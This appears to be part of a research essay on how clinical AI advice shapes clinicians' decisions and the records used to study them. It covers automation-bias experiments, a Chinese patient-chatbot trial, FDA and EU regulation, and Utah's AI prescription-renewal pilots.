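Consistency alone is poor evidence of belief. A program that always printed "Choice 1" would have zero entropy but no opinion about medicine. The 12 models' answers depend on the facts of the case, but their choices can still have several explanations. A model that recommends continued ventilation for the premature baby might give great weight to the parents' wishes, or it might overestimate her chance of a good recovery. The researchers tried to exclude cases in which the choice depended on medical evidence, but they did not measure what the models expected each treatment to achieve.

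Researchers should be able to separate perceived benefit from the treatment threshold more easily in a model than in a physician, because they can change the stated facts and ask again. Suppose a model recommends an operation when the stated survival gain is 10 percentage points, but not when it is 5. Its threshold is then between 5 and 10 points. If it also recommends the operation when no figure is given, it is acting as though the benefit is above that threshold. Researchers could then ask the model to estimate the benefit and check whether the estimate is consistent with that recommendation. This assumes that the model accepts the stated figures and keeps the same threshold throughout.

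Even if the answers agreed, they would not show how the model reached its recommendation. Chandak and colleagues leave open whether models represent the four values internally in a way that influences their decisions. Researchers could look for such a representation, or for one of a treatment's expected benefit, then alter it and see whether the advice changes as predicted. If reducing the represented benefit of an operation made the model both lower its estimate of that benefit and stop recommending the operation, that would be much stronger evidence that the model had believed the operation would help.

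## How automated advice changes later decisions and records

Software that recommends treatments can change the records that researchers use to study clinicians. Before a hospital installs it, A = 1 means that a clinician chose to treat, for whatever reason. Afterwards, A = 1 can also mean that the clinician went along with a recommendation. If developers train the next version on the new records, it learns partly from the software's earlier advice.

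Suppose clinicians left to themselves would treat 60 of every 100 similar patients. A hospital installs software that recommends treatment for all 100. The clinicians treat the same 60 as before and comply with the advice for half of the other 40, so 80 patients get the drug. An analyst then fits the threshold-logit model with a steepness of 1 and a threshold of 0, which makes perceived benefit equal to the log-odds of treatment:

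before: log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

after: log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

According to the model, perceived benefit has more than tripled, although nobody has learned anything new about the drug. Some clinicians may have followed the advice because rejecting it meant filling in a form, or because they feared having to explain a death after rejecting it. If so, the software lowered their treatment threshold. Others may have assumed that the software had detected something they had missed, and so raised their estimate of the benefit for that patient. Either explanation is consistent with the 80% figure.

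Advice can also make clinicians who hold almost the same opinion look very different. For example, clinicians might treat 51% of these patients without advice at one hospital and 49% at another, and each hospital's software might recommend whatever its clinicians usually choose. If clinicians follow the advice half the time when they disagree with it, the treatment rates become 75.5% and 24.5%. The model's estimate of perceived benefit is then 1.13 at the first hospital and −1.13 at the second.

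Retraining the software does not necessarily raise the treatment rate. If clinicians' own inclinations stay the same and they again comply in half of the 40 doubtful cases, the rate stays at 80%. But the new version was trained on records with an 80% treatment rate, so it may present its advice with higher confidence. If clinicians then comply in three-quarters of the doubtful cases, the rate reaches 90%. New doctors who learn local habits from their colleagues will see a near-consensus that the software helped to create.

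Meanwhile, the number of untreated patients has fallen from 40 to 10 per 100, and those 10 probably had unusually strong reasons to avoid the drug. Testing advice on old records depends on comparable untreated patients, so the more widely clinicians follow bad advice, the harder it is to discover that it is bad.

### Advice that reached doctors through their patients

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied this kind of influence in a month-long experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. They gave the advice to patients, not doctors. Some patients who booked an appointment online received a link to a large language model chatbot that would discuss their symptoms before the visit.

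The researchers randomly assigned 117 physicians to a group in which some appointments came with chatbot access and 62 to a group in which none did. They then randomly chose half of the first group's appointments to have access. Comparing patients with and without access who saw the same physician shows the effect of access. Comparing patients without access across the two groups shows whether the exposed physicians changed how they treated all their patients. The analysis covered 11,666 visits to exposed physicians and 6,010 to the others.

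Chen and colleagues did not assign different kinds of advice. Instead, they classified what the chatbot told the patients who used it.

| Topic | Recommended with no caution | Mentioned with a caution |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 87.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 3.8% | 90.8% |

Treatment changed in the same direction as the advice. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from an average of 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from an average of 23%. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of visits when they had access. If access affected only the patients who used the chatbot, using it lowered the chance of a prescription by 27 points and raised the chance of a test by 16.

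Before adjustment, 88.8% of visits without access led to a prescription, compared with 84.3% of those with access. The effects were concentrated among physicians who said they were open to patients' input, so these physicians were probably responding to what patients asked for. They may also have learned more about the individual patient, since they reported clearer descriptions of symptoms. In a belief model, however, the fall in log-odds from 2.07 to 1.68 would mean that the physicians had become less convinced that medicines help, even though the exposed physicians treated patients without access just as the unexposed physicians did, and the researchers found no lasting change in practice after the experiment.

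In this experiment, patients had used the chatbot before fewer than one in ten of the exposed physicians' visits. Physicians might well change their general habits if software advised them on every case.

Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution about medicines to developers' fear of legal liability. They put the patients' opening messages to six other language models. These models recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, but did so for medicines in only 10% to 56%. The wide range for medicines suggests that developers' choices matter. But caution can also be good advice when a chatbot cannot examine the patient. The study does not establish whether patients were better off. Return visits within two weeks fell slightly, which could mean that patients recovered or that they lost interest in going back.

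*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a different trial that detected no such influence. Physicians' notes did not differ significantly between patients who had used a chatbot beforehand and patients who had not. But a general comparison of notes could easily miss a shift of a few percentage points in prescribing.

### How clinicians respond to correct and incorrect advice

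When clinicians receive the advice themselves, some experiments find that they defer to it heavily. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Even among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

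The harm in practice also depends on how often the software is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the model made an incorrect prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Twelve readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which reports another pathology experiment, found that automation bias, or over-reliance on automated suggestions, occurred at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

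Explaining biased AI advice may not stop it from misleading clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

These experiments all concern diagnosis, where a reader can be clearly right or wrong. The best evidence on treatment comes from the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, in which physicians often improved on poor advice. The physicians chose from a grid of fluid and vasopressor treatments that five sepsis experts had rated in advance. Each physician received advice on all but one randomly chosen case.

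When physicians were shown a single recommendation, 26.8% of their decisions matched it exactly, compared with 8.0% of decisions made without advice. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

When the advice was poor, the share of physicians who chose a treatment next to the recommended one on the grid rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though the rise could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). When the advice was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. Under poor advice, these neighbouring treatments were the best choice far more often than treatments further away. Physicians apparently used a poor recommendation as a starting point and corrected it.

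The experts' ratings are opinions, not patient outcomes. If the experts and the participants shared a mistaken belief about fluids, the experiment would count a decision based on that belief as correct. The experiment does show clearly that advice can influence a decision even when the decision doesn't match the advice. One physician wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me", which suggests that even the presence of advice can change how a doctor decides.

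### What an override shows

Hospitals usually call a clinician's rejection of a recommendation an override. In the example at the start of this section, clinicians overrode the advice for 20 of 100 patients. If advice never provokes clinicians into doing the opposite, they would also have withheld the drug from those 20 patients without the software. The 80 acceptances are much less informative because they include 60 patients whom clinicians would have treated anyway and 20 whom they treated because of the advice. From these records alone, an analyst could say only that clinicians would have treated between 0% and 80% of the patients without the software.

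An override does not prove that the clinician doubted the drug. The patient may have refused it, the pharmacy may have run out, or a tired doctor may have dismissed the recommendation without reading it.

Advice can affect a decision even when the clinician overrides it. If a doctor plans to give one litre of fluid, sees a recommendation for two and gives one and a half, the software records an override, even though the advice increased the dose by half. Hospitals should therefore record the dose given as well as whether the clinician accepted the recommendation.

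If doctors override the software's advice mainly for frail patients, confounding by indication will make wise overrides look harmful when they are judged by patient outcomes. Even a randomised trial of the software would not show whether a particular override was right.

A low override rate may mean that the software is very good or that staff have stopped checking it. A hospital could find out which by giving staff simulated cases that include some deliberately wrong advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms.

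### Records that keep judgement and advice apart

Four kinds of data would help analysts to separate clinicians' own judgement from the influence of software.

| Data | What an analyst can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician's choice before seeing the advice | Who would have treated anyway and who switched | Clinicians may answer carelessly if they know that advice is coming |
| The advice shown, with the time and software version | Which decisions the software could have influenced, and in which direction | Nobody may have read it |
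| The reason for following or rejecting the advice | Whether a refusal, a shortage or a medical disagreement decided the matter | Busy clinicians may choose whichever reason is quickest to enter |
| Patients or periods without advice | What clinicians do unaided | Clinicians may apply what they learned from earlier advice |

The example is easier to interpret if clinicians record their choice before seeing the advice. They first enter "treat" for 60 patients and "do not treat" for 40, then switch 20 of those 40 to treatment after seeing the advice. An analyst who fits the belief model to the first answers gets 0.41, the same as before the software was introduced. The 20 switches measure the influence of the advice, but the analyst would need the clinicians' stated reasons to tell whether they were persuaded or complied reluctantly.

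A doctor who enters "do not treat" before seeing the software's advice may be less willing to switch, so the software will appear less influential than it would be if doctors weren't asked first. The hospital could measure this effect by asking for an initial decision for only a random half of patients.

A hospital can measure how often clinicians treat without advice by withholding it from a random sample of patients. If it did this for 1,000 of 10,000 similar patients, it could estimate an unaided treatment rate of 60% to within about 3 percentage points, easily enough to distinguish it from 80%. This is reasonable while nobody knows whether the advice helps. If there is already good evidence that it does, the hospital could introduce the software on different wards at different times and use the waiting wards for comparison.

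Doctors who receive advice for some patients may apply what they learn from it to patients for whom they receive none. Chen and colleagues checked for this by including physicians who had no chatbot access for any patient, and a hospital could likewise withhold advice from some doctors. Using records from before the software arrived is easier, but a new trial result or a change in fees may have altered practice since then.

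Developers need the same data when they update software that copies clinicians. If they train the new version on final choices instead of unaided ones, it will copy the previous version's advice as well as the clinicians' own judgment.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some treatment software as medical devices. The law exempts software that meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in non-binding guidance:

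- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace.
- It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines and published studies.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

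Software that gives treatment recommendations directly to patients is a device. So is software for critical, urgent decisions, because the health professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. A system that recommends vasopressor doses for a collapsing sepsis patient would presumably count as one. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

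In its guidance, the FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth criterion with a plain-language account of how they built and tested the software and what data they used. A thorough account would reveal whether the software learned to copy past treatment decisions, but the FDA does not specifically ask for this. It also does not ask whether earlier software influenced those decisions. A developer could describe the patients in detail without telling doctors that the "recommended" treatment is the one usually chosen in the past.

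The fourth criterion requires that professionals be able to review the advice, but it does not require them to do so. The results of Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that an explanation may not be enough to protect them from bad advice. Software that meets all four criteria falls outside the FDA's device rules, including those on monitoring after release. The guidance does not set out which duties apply to software that remains a device.

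The FDA generally reads the third criterion as favouring lists of options over a single instruction. This sensibly leaves room for judgement, but lists do not necessarily improve decisions. In the sepsis experiment, physicians shown several options chose the best treatment 47.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 places software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. An independent body must assess such software before sale, and the manufacturer must monitor it afterwards. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems of this kind as high-risk and requires developers to design them so that people can oversee and override them, and so that users stay aware of the danger of automation bias. The systems must also keep automatic logs, which could help analysts reconstruct what advice a clinician saw.

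The AI Act requires developers to examine their training data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If a system continues to learn after release, they must eliminate or reduce the risk of biased feedback as far as possible. The instructions for users must include relevant information about the training data "when appropriate", but the Act does not clearly require developers to tell doctors that a system copies past decisions. These duties were originally due to begin for medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

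### Software that renews and issues prescriptions

Utah allows software to renew some prescriptions, not just advise doctors. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes temporary agreements that relax state rules for particular companies. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, software from Doctronic, a health technology company, can renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written, but cannot start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the software can send renewals directly to the pharmacist. A group of drugs can move to the next phase once the company has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, if the office approves.

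According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. The pilot's initial term ran from October 2025 to October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026.

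A second company, Nolla Health, has permission to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and similar topical treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The software then prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews each case afterwards. In the last stage, physicians check a 10% sample each month and every case involving a side effect or a referral to a human. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

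States cannot waive federal requirements. A law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene on renewals.

Both pilots use agreement with physicians as evidence of safety. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with its recommendations in 91% of cases at first and 97% after a second review. Yesil rightly points out that such agreement does not prove that automated renewals prevent harm. If the reviewers see the recommendation before they decide, the figure also includes cases where they agreed only because they had seen it. In the 100-patient example, clinicians would have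 agreed with the software 60% of the time if they had decided first, but agreed 80% of the time after seeing its advice.

In its Doctronic pilot, Utah could keep the software's advice from influencing reviewers by having them record a decision from the patient's information alone. It could also compare how often reviewers agree with the software and how often they agree with one another. According to State of Utah slides on the pilot, the two rates were similar, which is reassuring if the reviewers worked independently.

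Every prescription in these pilots is issued under the licence of a supervising physician. This makes someone accountable, but it could mislead researchers who later use pharmacy data to study what doctors believe. Once the software prescribes directly, the data may show a doctor's name on a prescription that no doctor considered before the patient received it. Unless the data mark the prescription as issued by software, researchers fitting a belief model will count it as that doctor's choice.
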